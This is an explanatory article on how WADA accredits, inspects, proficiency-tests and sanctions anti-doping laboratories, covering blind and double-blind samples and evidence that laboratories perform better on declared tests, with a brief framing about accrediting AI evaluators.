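# How WADA accredits, tests and suspends anti-doping laboratories, and what accredited AI evaluators would need

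## What do anti-doping laboratories do, and why are they accredited?

Anti-doping laboratories analyse athletes' urine and blood for prohibited substances and methods. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) writes the anti-doping rules for most international sport, and only laboratories it has accredited or approved may analyse the samples. They analysed 256,770 samples in 2022, 6.4 per cent more than in 2021, according to WADA's *2022 Anti-Doping Testing Figures* (2024). The number rose again in 2023, to its highest level since before the pandemic, WADA's director general Olivier Niggli said in Athletics Africa's *WADA publishes 2023 Testing Figures Report*.

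WADA also checks the laboratories. It sends them samples whose content it knows, inspects their premises, and withdraws accreditation from those that fail, either for a time (suspension) or outright (revocation). The binding rules are in WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (ISL), whose 2027 edition replaces the 2021 edition on 1 January 2027. Anyone accrediting AI capability evaluators, the bodies that measure what an AI model can do, would face many of the same problems, which people in anti-doping have dealt with for more than twenty years.

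### The path of a urine sample

An anti-doping organisation, such as a national agency or an international sports federation, chooses the athlete and sends an officer to collect a urine sample. The athlete divides the sample between two bottles, A and B, and seals both. The bottles carry a code number that also appears on the doping control form, but the laboratory's copy of the form omits the athlete's name.

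Under the 2027 edition, laboratory staff log the date and time of arrival, check for leaks, broken seals and mismatched codes, and give the sample an internal code. From then on, they record who holds the sample and each aliquot (a small portion drawn off for analysis) at every step. This record is called the chain of custody. Staff may not try to find out whose sample it is. If the athlete's name appears on the paperwork, that counts as an irregularity, and the laboratory normally has to ask the organisation in writing whether to go ahead with the analysis.

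The laboratory stores the B bottle in a freezer. An analyst takes small portions of urine from the A bottle for the initial test, which screens for a broad range of substances, usually by chromatography coupled to mass spectrometry. The chromatograph separates the compounds in the urine, and the spectrometer helps to identify them by the masses of their fragments. The analyst also runs control samples with and without the target substances. Most athletes' samples show nothing suspicious and are not analysed further.

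If a sample looks suspicious, the analyst takes a fresh aliquot from the A bottle, checks that the bottle's code still matches the internal code, and runs a confirmation procedure. The 2027 edition requires this procedure to be at least as selective as the screen and, if possible, to use a different extraction or technique. For many substances, the laboratory only has to identify the substance. For those with a threshold, it normally measures three aliquots and compares their mean with a decision limit. WADA sets this limit so that a result above it means, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that the true level exceeds the threshold. WADA accepts that this will miss some dopers in order to accuse fewer innocent people. If a result is above the threshold but not above the decision limit, the laboratory reports it as negative and suggests that the organisation consider testing the athlete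 again.

At least two qualified scientists independently review every positive before the laboratory enters it in ADAMS, WADA's online database. The laboratory normally does this within 20 days of receiving the sample. It reports a confirmed positive as an adverse analytical finding, meaning that the sample contains a prohibited substance or shows use of a prohibited method. It reports an atypical finding when the result needs more investigation, for example because the substance is a growth promoter that can come from contaminated meat. Otherwise, it reports a negative finding or states that it did not analyse the sample.

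After an adverse finding, the organisation in charge of the case can order analysis of the B bottle. The athlete may watch the opening with up to two representatives, and an independent witness attends if none of them comes. If the B bottle does not confirm the finding, the result counts as negative. Under the 2027 edition, the B analysis stays in the same laboratory as the A analysis, barring exceptional circumstances. Repeating the analysis there protects well against a swapped or contaminated aliquot but much less well against a faulty method, since the same people using the same method will probably make the same mistake twice.

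### What each kind of error costs

A false adverse finding is a reported positive that is wrong. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, the system's governing document, the presence of a prohibited substance is itself a violation, so the laboratory's report can be nearly the whole case against an athlete. The usual ban for a steroid is four years, which is a large part of most sporting careers and enough to end many.

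(A correct adverse finding need not end in a ban. The athlete may hold a therapeutic use exemption, a permission to take the substance for a medical condition. "False" refers only to the laboratory's error.)

Athletes have few ways to contest a laboratory's work or to find out if its accreditation is unreliable. WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2004) reproduces the Code's rule at the time, that hearing panels presume an accredited laboratory followed the standard. The athlete has to show a departure from it before the anti-doping organisation must prove that the departure did not cause the finding. The 2027 edition also bars third parties from demanding a laboratory's results in WADA's own test programme, on the ground that WADA already monitors them continually. Accreditation thus replaces an argument about the laboratory's competence that the parties would otherwise have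 in many hearings.

Positives are also rare, so even a small error rate could make a substantial share of them false. Adverse findings made up 0.77 per cent of samples worldwide in 2022 and 0.75 per cent (93 samples) in the French testing programme in 2024, according to the French anti-doping agency's *Activity Report 2024* (AFLD, 2025). The 2022 rate amounts to about 2,000 findings worldwide. If laboratories wrongly reported one clean sample in a thousand as positive, they would produce about 255 false findings a year, or about one in eight of all positives.

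A false negative finding is a positive that the laboratory should have reported but missed. It protects a doper and is hard to notice, because the athlete has no reason to complain, the organisation sees a clean result, and the competitors who lose out are unaware of it. Under the 2027 edition, two reviewers look at the data from every initial test. But a negative initial test normally leads to no confirmation or B analysis, and the laboratory need not prepare a file of supporting evidence unless a hearing or disciplinary body asks for one. Some misses are discovered years later, when WADA or an anti-doping organisation has a stored sample reanalysed, often with a better method.

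WADA sets minimum levels at which a laboratory must consistently detect particular substances, so whether a laboratory "should have reported" one of them depends partly on how much was in the sample. A new drug that nobody can test for yet will also go undetected, but that is not the laboratory's mistake.

Without outside testing, a laboratory would learn a lot about its false adverse findings, because athletes contest them, but almost nothing about its false negatives. To find false negatives, someone has to send the laboratory a sample whose contents they already know.

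### Who does what

WADA writes the standards and accredits and monitors the laboratories, which often belong to universities, hospitals or companies. Most of the samples come from anti-doping organisations, which are national agencies, international federations and the organisers of events such as the Olympic Games. These organisations pick the athletes to test, choose the laboratory, pay for the analysis and bring the case against an athlete who tests positive.

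In 2012 WADA's science department ran the accreditation programme with a group of laboratory experts, according to *Harmonization of anti-doping rules in a global context* (2012). Such experts now sit on the Laboratory Expert Advisory Group, which reviews the laboratories' performance and recommends sanctions to WADA's leadership. A laboratory that WADA suspends can in most cases appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne, which also hears appeals in athletes' doping cases.

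National accreditation bodies are outside this group. They certify laboratories of every kind, and their certificate is the first approval an anti-doping laboratory needs.

### Two layers of approval

ISO/IEC 17025 is the general international standard for the competence of testing laboratories, whether they test drinking water or athletes' samples. Its requirements include staff competence, suitable equipment, validated methods and proper records. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits laboratories to this standard. Its schedule for the Drug Control Centre at King's College London lists the accredited tests individually, including the measurement of urine acidity with test strips (UKAS, 2025).

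WADA accepts such a certificate only from a body that has signed the mutual recognition arrangement of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which links the national bodies. ILAC and WADA signed a memorandum on their cooperation in 2007 and renewed it in 2021.

WADA accreditation adds to the requirements of general laboratory accreditation. According to the American accreditation body A2LA, it brings criteria specific to sport, strict rules on custody and reporting, and closer oversight. A2LA notes that FIFA, football's world federation, has its samples analysed only in laboratories that meet both sets of requirements. WADA's approval is also short-term. The certificate for the Austrian laboratory in Seibersdorf, for example, authorises doping analyses only from 1 January to 31 December 2026.

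The two approvals overlap in practice. Under the 2027 edition, national assessors inspecting an anti-doping laboratory must use WADA's laboratory rules as a reference alongside the general standard. If a laboratory loses its ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, WADA has grounds to sanction it. However, a WADA suspension should not automatically end a laboratory's ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, because the national body makes its own assessment.

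### The order of WADA's texts

Below the Code stands the ISL, and below the ISL, according to the 2027 edition, come several kinds of shorter text.

- **Technical documents** give detailed instructions on one subject, such as decision limits or the scoring of laboratories. They are binding, and WADA's Executive Committee approves them.
- **Technical letters** deal with particular problems as they arise, for instance how to report one substance. They are binding too and normally take effect at once.
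- **Laboratory guidelines** recommend good practice. Laboratories need not follow them, though WADA encourages it.
- **Technical notes** contain confidential advice on methods, which WADA gives to the laboratories and does not publish. These are also voluntary.

A new technical document overrides earlier texts on the same subject, including the ISL, so the ranking is not strict. Much of what matters for checking laboratories is in technical documents. In the 2027 edition, one covers the test programme and another covers how performance is evaluated. Laboratories may not apply a new, lower reporting limit to samples collected before it took effect, but they must apply a change that favours the athlete as soon as WADA has approved and published it.

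### From the Olympic committee to a network of 30 laboratories

Before WADA took over, the International Olympic Committee accredited the laboratories. According to the 2004 edition of the ISL, laboratories had to meet both the new standard and ISO/IEC 17025 by 1 January 2004, so WADA's scheme has required both approvals since it began.

WADA's documents give different dates for when the first standard took effect. The *International Standard for Laboratories* (2021) gives November 2002, and the 2027 edition repeats this. According to the 2004 edition, however, WADA circulated version 1.0 for comment in November 2002, and the standard was to take effect on 1 January 2004. The 2004 edition is probably more reliable here, because WADA wrote it during the transition. WADA has since revised the standard many times. Its Executive Committee approved the 2021 edition on 15 September 2020 and the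 2027 edition on 5 December 2025.

There were 30 accredited laboratories worldwide as of 10 February 2026, according to German Sport University Cologne's *Doping Control*. One of the newest, in Shanghai, was accredited on 2 December 2025, which made China the fourth country with two laboratories, after the United States, Germany and Spain, according to China Daily's *Shanghai Anti-Doping Lab earns WADA accreditation* (2025). If every other host country has one, the 30 laboratories are in 26 countries, and most nations have to send their samples abroad. A2LA says that WADA limits the number of laboratories in each economy, based on regional need as well as scientific capability. Some other laboratories are approved only to analyse blood markers for the Athlete Biological Passport, a record of an athlete's values over time.

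### Proficiency testing, blind and double-blind

Proficiency testing checks a laboratory by having it analyse samples whose content the organiser knows. In WADA's programme, the External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS), each participating laboratory should analyse at least 20 such samples in a calendar year, according to a WADA feature republished by AIMS, an alliance of sports federations. If the 30 laboratories had shared the athlete samples of 2022 equally, each would have analysed about 8,600, or roughly 430 for every EQAS sample at that minimum.

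How much a test sample reveals about a laboratory depends on what the laboratory knows about the sample. WADA uses some samples for teaching and tells the laboratory what they contain. In WADA's usage, a **blind** sample is one that the laboratory knows is a test but whose contents it does not know. A **double-blind** sample arrives as if it came from an athlete, so the laboratory does not know it is a test and cannot take more care over it than usual.

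Forensic scientists often use "blind" to describe a proficiency test that the analyst believes is real casework, which WADA calls double-blind. A crime laboratory that reports good results in blind tests may therefore have passed a much harder check than an anti-doping laboratory that reports the same.

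## How does a laboratory gain and keep accreditation?

Before WADA accredits a laboratory, the laboratory must analyse at least 40 blind samples, in three sets, and find a funder, a mentor and enough customers. Under Article 4.1 of the 2027 edition of the ISL, it starts as an applicant, may spend up to three years as a candidate and up to three more on probation, and then receives a certificate that WADA renews every year. Most of this carries over from the 2021 edition.

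### The application

A laboratory's eligibility depends first on its host country. Under the 2027 edition, the country must have paid its annual contribution to WADA and ratified the UNESCO convention against doping in sport. It must also have a national anti-doping agency that complies with the Code and runs a robust testing programme. Without one, the laboratory would have no steady nearby source of properly collected samples. WADA can make an exception if other anti-doping organisations in the region support the application.

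WADA used to apply the condition on national agencies to accredited laboratories as well, so a laboratory could lose its work because of an agency's failings. In June 2016, WADA suspended the Madrid laboratory because it had declared Spain's anti-doping agency non-compliant that March (WADA, 2016). Neither the 2021 nor the 2027 edition lists an agency's non-compliance among the grounds for suspending a laboratory. If an agency's non-compliance leaves a laboratory short of samples, WADA may now let the laboratory keep its accreditation and require extra internal tests and audits to keep the staff in practice.

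The laboratory must then collect letters of support. Its host organisation, such as a university or hospital, guarantees at least three years of funding, along with premises, equipment and staff. Anti-doping organisations together guarantee at least 3,000 samples a year, including at least 2,500 urine samples. These guarantees make it less likely that a laboratory will open and then run out of money or work. WADA may also ask for a business plan.

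WADA's Executive Committee may refuse even a complete application because the region does not need another laboratory, "or for any other reason(s)".

### The candidate stage

A candidate pays a non-refundable fee and fills in a questionnaire on its funding, staff, security, equipment and methods. WADA also asks about customs rules, because a laboratory must import test samples and reference materials and sometimes send athletes' samples abroad. Candidates are not allowed to test for anti-doping organisations, so they have running costs but no income from that work.

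Every candidate needs a mentor, an accredited laboratory that trains the candidate's staff until the end of probation. The staff have to learn some material that is not public, such as the advice in WADA's confidential technical notes. WADA decides case by case which confidential methods and test kits the candidate may have.

When the candidate is ready, WADA sends it at least ten blind samples and inspects its premises at the candidate's expense. The candidate has 20 days to report its results, about as long as an accredited laboratory normally takes with an athlete's sample. WADA does not expect the candidate to have every method working at this point. If the samples or the inspection reveal faults, the candidate normally has 30 days to correct them.

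A candidate should be ready for this test within two years and must resolve all the faults within three. If it does not, and WADA grants no extension, the Laboratory Expert Advisory Group recommends that the Executive Committee withdraw its candidate status. The laboratory may then apply again, although WADA can reject repeated applications.

### Probation and the final test

During probation, the laboratory pays a second fee and analyses at least 15 blind samples in several rounds over about 12 months. WADA comments on the results so that the laboratory can improve its methods. Over the same period, the laboratory must also obtain ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation, start at least two research projects, take out insurance and document its independence.

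The final accreditation test consists of at least 15 more blind samples and another site visit. The laboratory must report its results within seven days of opening the samples. WADA uses the test to check whether the laboratory's science is sound and whether it can handle several samples at once.

A final test of 15 samples is a light load, though. A laboratory with the minimum workload of 3,000 samples a year receives about 58 a week. Because the test samples are not double-blind, the laboratory also knows it is being tested and can put its best analysts on them. A laboratory that fails is therefore probably not ready, but passing is weaker evidence that it can cope with a normal week.

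WADA reduces some of this risk by requiring a new laboratory, for its first year, to consult another accredited laboratory before it reports any adverse or atypical finding. WADA may extend this period. The rule adds little work, because at the worldwide rate of 0.77 per cent, a laboratory with 3,000 samples would have about 23 adverse findings in the year. Samples it reports as negative need no second opinion, so the rule protects athletes from false accusations but does not catch doping that the new laboratory misses.

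### What the continuing duties are for

WADA requires an accredited laboratory to keep up its workload so that it stays proficient. This is sensible because positives are rare. A laboratory that tests 300 samples a year would see about two adverse findings, too few for its analysts to stay practised at confirming them. The 2027 edition also sets a separate minimum for urine samples, which closes a gap in the 2021 edition. Under that edition, a laboratory could make up its numbers with blood samples for the Athlete Biological Passport, which use only a few of its methods.

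Laboratories must do research because dopers change drugs, and a laboratory that only repeats established methods will fall behind. Under the 2027 edition, each laboratory must publish at least one peer-reviewed paper every two years and contribute to at least one conference a year. A laboratory that learns of a new doping substance or method must tell WADA within 60 days. WADA alerts the other laboratories once it knows that athletes are using the substance or method.

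A laboratory must also keep its ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. To save time, WADA lets it add a new substance to a method without first going back to its national accreditation body, if that body has already approved the method. A method that is new to anti-doping needs WADA's approval and an extension of the laboratory's ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation. Once the accreditation covers a method, WADA treats the method as fit for purpose, and the laboratory does not have to show its validation data to third parties. An athlete who doubts the method therefore has to trust that the accreditation body checked it properly.

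Laboratories must carry at least two million US dollars a year of professional liability insurance, presumably so that anyone harmed by a wrong report can recover damages. A top footballer banned for four years would lose more than that.

All staff sign a code of ethics and must report breaches to the laboratory's director, who passes them on to WADA. If they suspect the director, they report directly to WADA. Candidates and laboratories on probation may not accept samples from individual athletes or people acting for them, because an athlete who could have urine tested privately would learn how long before a competition to stop taking a drug.

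WADA changed several of these requirements between the two editions:

| Requirement | 2021 edition | 2027 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor for candidates | Encouraged | Compulsory |
| Minimum workload | 3,000 samples of any type | 3,000 samples, at least 2,500 of them urine |
| Deadline for a new laboratory's supporters to provide that workload | End of the second calendar year after accreditation | End of the first full calendar year after accreditation |
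| Time limit on probation | None | Three years, barring exceptional circumstances |
| Time to correct faults after the final test | Six months | One year |
| Research budget | At least 7 per cent of the budget for anti-doping work | A defined annual budget, with no set percentage |
| Renewed letters of support | Every two years | When WADA asks |

### Independence from sport and government

Both editions require a laboratory to be administratively and operationally independent. Administrative independence means that no anti-doping organisation, sports body or sports ministry, nor any of their board members, staff or officials, may run the laboratory or have a connection with it. Operational independence means that the laboratory must control its own budget, purchases, staffing, research, analyses and reports. Control of the budget matters because someone who can delay an order for reference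 materials can stop a laboratory from testing for a particular drug without giving any instruction about a sample.

iNADO, the association of national anti-doping agencies, argues in *Independence of the Doping Control Process* (2026) that everyone involved in doping control needs independence. Otherwise, people may put a government's glory, sport's commercial interests or a country's reputation above protecting athletes.

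WADA has tightened its rule on laboratory independence over time. *International Standard for Laboratories 2019 Summary of Major Changes* lists laboratory independence among the important modifications to the 2016 edition. The 2016 edition was in force when investigators found that the Moscow laboratory had taken orders from Russia's sports ministry. WADA made these changes before the new Code of 2021. The 2021 edition gave laboratories until 1 January 2022 to comply, unless WADA approved otherwise. The 2027 edition has no such exception. It also extends the ban from government bodies "responsible for" sport performance to their subsidiaries and to bodies "related to" sport performance.

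One change may instead loosen the rules. The 2021 edition required a laboratory to manage its affairs without "hindrance, interference or direction" from anyone. The 2027 edition replaces this with "obstruction, interference, or manipulation", which leaves out "direction". This may only be a change of wording, since any laboratory inside a university takes some direction from the university. But a host that openly gave its laboratory instructions would have been harder to defend under the old wording.

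It is also unclear whether a tie to a laboratory's host counts as a "connection" to the laboratory. The rule mentions the board members of anti-doping organisations but does not address this point. The Shanghai laboratory, for example, is part of Shanghai University of Sport. In June 2025, the board of the International Testing Agency (ITA), which runs anti-doping programmes for sports federations and event organisers, discussed a proposal to give the university's president a seat as an independent member, according to minutes from the ITA (2026). Candidates for these seats had to pass WADA's Nominations Committee and be acceptable to its Executive Committee. This was only a proposal, and nothing in the minutes suggests a breach.

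A more basic weakness is that the independence rule covers who runs a laboratory but not who its customers are. A national agency may not administer the laboratory, but if it supplies most of the required 3,000 samples, it could put the laboratory's accreditation at risk by sending them elsewhere. The volume rule therefore gives large customers power over the laboratory. Laboratories may also accept research grants and other money from sports bodies and governments.

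A laboratory's independence does not make it neutral between the two sides of a doping case. Under the 2027 edition, a laboratory gives expert testimony when an anti-doping organisation, WADA or a hearing panel requests it, but it may not testify directly for athletes or their lawyers.

### Inspections

WADA may inspect a laboratory at any time, on site, remotely or by auditing its documents. It normally gives the director written notice, a draft agenda and a list of the documents it wants. In exceptional circumstances, it may arrive unannounced. On either kind of visit, the inspectors may have the laboratory analyse test samples, and they may order stored A or B samples to be reanalysed there or in another laboratory.

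Under Article 6.1.2 of the 2027 edition, a member of WADA's staff leads the inspection team, which includes members of the Laboratory Expert Advisory Group and, where needed, outside specialists. Directors or scientists from other accredited laboratories may take part, and the national accreditation body may send observers. The laboratory can object to anyone who is not on WADA's staff, for instance over a conflict of interest, but WADA may overrule the objection.

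With only about 30 laboratories in the network, such conflicts are hard to avoid. A director who inspects a colleague's laboratory one year may be inspected by that colleague the next, which is a reason to be lenient. But few people outside the network know the methods well enough to spot a faulty one. Having WADA's own staff lead the inspection team is a reasonable compromise.

WADA prioritises laboratory visits by risk. It considers each laboratory's results in the test programme and in routine work, failures to introduce compulsory methods, lack of independence, low sample numbers and little research. Information from informants or investigators can also prompt a visit. WADA sets no fixed interval between inspections but aims to assess every laboratory "within a reasonable timeframe". The corresponding article of the 2021 edition reserved WADA's right to inspect but did not explain how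 it would set priorities.

This works well for finding laboratories that are struggling, but less well for finding dishonest ones, because most of the warning signs come from the laboratory's own results and records. A laboratory that falsified selected results but did well on its test samples would look like a low priority until someone reported it.

After an inspection, WADA has 30 days to deliver its report. The laboratory then normally has another 30 days to correct the faults and report its corrections. Each year, WADA tells the laboratories which of them it assessed, but the article does not oblige it to publish the reports. National accreditation bodies also inspect laboratories, with at least one assessor trained in WADA's rules, and WADA should receive a summary.

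### Taking stored samples away

Laboratories keep samples for some time after reporting on them, so WADA can check their past work on real athletes. Under Article 6.1.3 of the 2027 edition, it may remove samples during an investigation or as part of its monitoring and have another laboratory analyse them. It can notify the original laboratory and the organisation that collected the samples beforehand or within a reasonable time afterwards, which leaves little opportunity for tampering if WADA moves quickly. WADA is responsible for the chain of custody until the samples reach the other laboratory, or it may order the original laboratory to send them. WADA pays at first and can recover the cost if the reanalysis reveals faults.

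This power can help athletes as well as catch dopers. If WADA discovers that a laboratory has reported false positives with a particular method, it can recheck other positives from the same method. Under the 2021 edition, it does not need the consent of athletes who already face charges, as long as it does not use the new results against them.

WADA may also have laboratories reanalyse anonymised samples, purely as a quality check. The 2021 edition provides for laboratories to exchange samples they have reported as negative. The 2027 edition also provides for an exchange but no longer limits it to negative samples. Neither edition specifies how many samples WADA should recheck.

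The number of samples reanalysed matters a great deal. Suppose a laboratory analyses 3,000 samples a year, reports 23 as positive and misses one true positive in three. It would have missed about 11 or 12, scattered among nearly 3,000 reported negatives. If WADA picked 100 of those negatives at random and a second laboratory reanalysed them without error, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of finding no missed positives. Random rechecks on this scale would fail to detect a very poor laboratory most of the time. Reanalysis works much better when intelligence or unusual data point to particular samples.

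If a second laboratory finds something the first missed, it may have a more sensitive method, so the first laboratory was not necessarily at fault. WADA can also only reanalyse samples that are still in storage. If someone has already swapped or destroyed the urine, a second laboratory may be unable to recover the original result.

### Shanghai, and who can afford to join

The newest Chinese laboratory, in Shanghai, took about four and a quarter years to go from candidacy to accreditation, and about seven from the start of construction. Construction began in 2018, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai lab becomes second WADA-authorized anti-doping lab in China* (2025). The laboratory became a candidate in September 2021 and entered probation in September 2024, China Daily reported, and WADA accredited it on 2 December 2025. The candidate stage took three years, the most that the 2021 edition normally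 allows, and probation took about 15 months.

In September 2024, WADA approved the Shanghai laboratory to analyse blood only for the Athlete Biological Passport, as the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2024) reported. The laboratory has had full accreditation since December 2025, but it still needs a second opinion on every positive result until December 2026, or longer if WADA extends the period.

The Shanghai laboratory should have no trouble finding samples, because China could give it a full workload by redirecting less than half of those it sends abroad. China's national anti-doping agency, CHINADA, had 29,443 samples analysed in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The Beijing laboratory analysed 21,079 of them, and Shanghai analysed 310, all blood. The other 8,054 went abroad, and 7,873 of these were urine, more than three times the new minimum.

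Other laboratories would lose work. Barcelona analysed 2,600 of the samples that the agency collected inside China, and Ghent analysed 1,598. A new laboratory backed by a large national programme can therefore take work from established ones that need to reach the same minimum.

In a country with little testing, the anti-doping agency cannot guarantee 3,000 samples, and the laboratory would have to pay staff, fees and inspection costs for years before earning anything from full sample analysis. Admitting laboratories by need could in principle correct this disadvantage, since WADA can turn down another laboratory in a well-served region. But if need is measured by the number of samples waiting for analysis, a region that tests few athletes will appear to need very little.

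There is no worldwide shortage of samples. Those analysed in 2022 would have been enough for about 85 laboratories to meet the minimum if organisations had shared them out evenly. The samples are spread unevenly because each organisation chooses its own laboratory and the large programmes are concentrated in a few countries.

WADA offers two ways around the problem. Neighbouring organisations can pool their samples at one regional laboratory, or a laboratory can seek a lighter approval to analyse only blood samples for the athlete biological passport. For the lighter approval, the 2027 edition requires guarantees of only 300 blood samples a year, and the laboratory may be accredited to ISO 15189, the standard for medical laboratories, instead of ISO/IEC 17025. The laboratory must be in a region that no fully accredited laboratory can serve, and its supporters must explain why they cannot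 use an existing one. WADA has approved a clinical laboratory in Panama City for passport blood only.

The rules favour rich regions as places to build a laboratory, but it is much less clear that they leave athletes elsewhere with worse testing. Frozen urine can be shipped safely, and a busy laboratory abroad will probably make fewer mistakes than a local one that finds two positives a year. It is also harder for the athlete's own government to pressure a laboratory abroad. Poorer regions mainly lose local expertise, quick results and the chance to train scientists who could one day run a laboratory there.

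## How do blind and double-blind test samples work?

Each accredited laboratory analyses 20 or more scored test samples a year. About 15 are blind, and five are double-blind, disguised as athletes' samples.

Juris Meija of the National Research Council Canada and Osquel Barroso of WADA presented *WADA External Quality Assessment Scheme (EQAS) and its new statistical framework* at a workshop in September 2023. It lists three rounds of five blind samples a year, five double-blind samples, and two or three educational samples, which WADA uses to teach laboratories or to gather data.

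These figures match the minimums in WADA's *ISL* (2021), which also requires at least three of the 20 scored samples to contain a substance with a threshold. WADA's *2027 International Standard for Laboratories* (2026) gives no numbers and refers readers to a separate technical document on the test programme, so from 2027 WADA can change the numbers without revising the standard.

Under the 2021 edition, WADA may send more than the minimum number of samples to a laboratory that has performed badly or that informants have raised doubts about. It may do the same for a laboratory that receives fewer than 100 samples a year for a specialised method, since its analysts get little practice.

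According to Meija and Barroso, WADA also prepares special sets for accreditation decisions, inspections, investigations, the Olympic and Paralympic Games, and the lifting of suspensions or restrictions. Laboratories that analyse blood for the Athlete Biological Passport receive separate samples every month. At a major event, WADA and the organiser may mix double-blind samples in with the athletes' samples, and under the 2027 edition the laboratory must analyse them satisfactorily as a condition of testing at the event.

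### Making a sample with a known answer

Some test samples are blanks, which contain nothing prohibited and show whether a laboratory reports false adverse findings. WADA also makes more difficult negative samples from permitted substances that leave the same metabolites (breakdown products) as prohibited ones. A laboratory that relies on a shared metabolite to identify a prohibited substance could accuse an innocent person. Other samples contain additives that a doper might use to dilute the urine or to break down or hide the drug.

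The simplest way to make a positive sample is to spike clean urine with a drug or its metabolites. The organiser controls the concentration and can make a large batch. But the body turns a drug into several metabolites in characteristic proportions, and laboratories often look for those instead of the drug. Spiked urine with the wrong mixture may be easier or harder to analyse than an athlete's, and an experienced analyst may notice the difference.

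For this reason, WADA prefers urine from controlled administration studies, also called excretion studies, in which volunteers take the drug and researchers collect their urine. The 2021 edition recommends this especially for double-blind samples. Under that edition, if ethical limits or a lack of pharmaceutical-grade drug rule out such a study, the organiser should spike the urine with a realistic mixture of metabolites. So unapproved drugs with unknown side effects are probably the hardest to put into a realistic test.

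If a substance has no threshold, the organiser can set its concentration at or above the level that every laboratory must be able to detect. For some substances that are banned at all times, it may use as little as half that level, and it uses still weaker samples for education. Samples with threshold substances normally contain more than half the threshold, so a laboratory may have to measure a substance accurately and report a negative because the amount is below the threshold.

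For a substance without a threshold, the organiser only needs to be sure that it is present. For a threshold substance, it also needs a number to compare with the laboratories' measurements. The 2021 edition allows three sources for this assigned value:

- **A nominal value** is calculated from the recipe. If a technician adds 2 milligrams of a drug to 10 litres of clean urine, the nominal value is 200 nanograms per millilitre.
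- **A reference value** normally comes from careful measurement by a method more accurate than the routine ones.
- **A consensus value** comes from the results of the participating laboratories themselves.

The recipe can't provide the correct value for urine from an excretion study, because nobody knows in advance how much of the dose will end up in the urine. These samples are the most realistic, but they need a reference or consensus value. A consensus value can be wrong if most laboratories make the same mistake, and the one laboratory that measured correctly then looks like the outlier.

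According to Meija and Barroso, WADA's programme also checks samples with threshold substances for homogeneity and stability. Homogeneity means that every bottle in a batch has the same content. Organisers of such programmes usually test for it by measuring several randomly chosen bottles at least twice each and checking whether the bottles differ by more than the repeat measurements do. To test stability, they keep some bottles under the conditions expected in storage and transport and measure them again later. Without these checks, WADA could penalise a laboratory for a wrong result caused by a drug that had decayed in transit.

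### From the organiser to the laboratory

Laboratories know that blind samples come from WADA's sample provider. WADA requires them to treat these samples much like athletes' samples and use the same methods. Staff may not tune an instrument or change a column for these samples unless the maintenance was already scheduled. Laboratories may not discuss the samples with each other until all of them have reported their results, and those that do risk suspension or revocation of their accreditation. They also may not ask another laboratory for a second opinion.

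These rules make collusion risky and forbid obvious special treatment. But they cannot stop an analyst from looking at a faint signal twice.

For double-blind samples, the 2021 edition requires only that an anti-doping organisation deliver them and that they be indistinguishable from routine samples. It does not describe the false paperwork or the invented athlete. A public recipe would help laboratories see through the disguise, so this is reasonable. The path of a real sample does show what a convincing delivery needs:

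1. The anti-doping organisation needs the prepared urine in its usual A and B bottles, with seals and code numbers that look like those on its other samples.
2. Someone has to fill in a doping control form. The laboratory's copy carries no name, so there is no need for a full false identity, but details such as sport, sex and collection date have to be plausible and fit the urine.
3. The bottles should travel with a normal batch, by the normal courier.
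4. The laboratory logs, analyses and reports the sample as usual. Staff may consult another laboratory about it, as they could with an athlete's sample. If they work out that it is a test, they may not pass that on.
5. WADA compares the report with the known content. The organisation must also know which sample was false, or it may open a case against an athlete who does not exist.

The urine itself could reveal that a sample is a test. Under the 2021 edition, laboratories measure the steroid profile, a set of natural steroids and their ratios, in nearly all urine test samples. A person's profile tends to stay fairly steady over time, which is why the Athlete Biological Passport can use it. If WADA sent one laboratory several bottles of the same volunteer's urine, supposedly from different athletes, an alert analyst might notice that the profiles were similar.

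A positive result can also make analysts suspect a test sample, because positives are so rare. If all five double-blind samples were positive, they would make up more than one in six of the positives at a laboratory with the minimum workload. Analysts might then take special care whenever a sample looks positive. But by then the initial screen has already detected the drug, so the sample has still tested whether the laboratory would miss it in routine work.

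### Do laboratories do better when they know?

Most of the evidence comes from medical and workplace drug testing, where American writers use "open" for what WADA calls "blind". Here, a test sample is "declared" if the laboratory knows it is a test and "concealed" if it does not.

In 1977, a national study in the United States directly compared how laboratories performed on declared and concealed test samples. Most performed acceptably on declared samples that came by mail, but many did poorly when identical samples arrived as if from patients. False negatives and false positives were both more frequent in the concealed samples, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). Harder samples cannot explain the difference, since the contents were the same.

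The best-known study, by Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the Centers for Disease Control, was published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1985. They monitored 13 laboratories that served 262 methadone treatment centres, which submitted prepared urine as if it came from their patients. The laboratories' miss rates ranged from 11 to 94 per cent for barbiturates, from 19 to 100 per cent for amphetamines and from 0 to 100 per cent for cocaine. False positives were rarer, but their rates reached 37 per cent for amphetamines and 66 per cent for methadone. The researchers concluded that laboratories take greater care with samples they know to be tests.

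Declared tests from the same period produced much better results. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that accuracy was usually 90 to 95 per cent among about 350 voluntary participants in one American programme and 94.9 per cent among 465 laboratories in another. Only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had enrolled in such programmes, so the weakest may not have taken part. The 1985 study covered different laboratories and samples, so the gap between its results and these figures does not measure the effect of concealment. The 1977 comparison is better evidence of that effect.

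The effect probably runs in the same direction in anti-doping today, but its size is much less clear. The laboratories in these studies worked decades ago, with older instruments and less outside supervision. WADA's laboratories confirm positives by mass spectrometry, and national assessors check their records, which should reduce careless errors in routine work. But a laboratory that could lose its accreditation over a few bad results has a strong reason to take extra care with declared samples.

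Hundl and colleagues also cite an analysis suggesting that concealed testing could cut error rates by as much as 46 per cent. The estimate depends on how biased the test-takers are and what penalties they face, so it would be a mistake to expect the same reduction from WADA's programme.

WADA could settle much of this with its own data, but it does not appear to have published a comparison of its laboratories' blind and double-blind results. Meija and Barroso's presentation does not include one. With 30 laboratories, the minimum programme produces 450 blind and 150 double-blind results a year. If laboratories got 1 per cent of the blind samples and 3 per cent of the double-blind samples wrong, five years of results would probably be enough to show the difference, even though no laboratory would have analysed more than about 25 double-blind samples.

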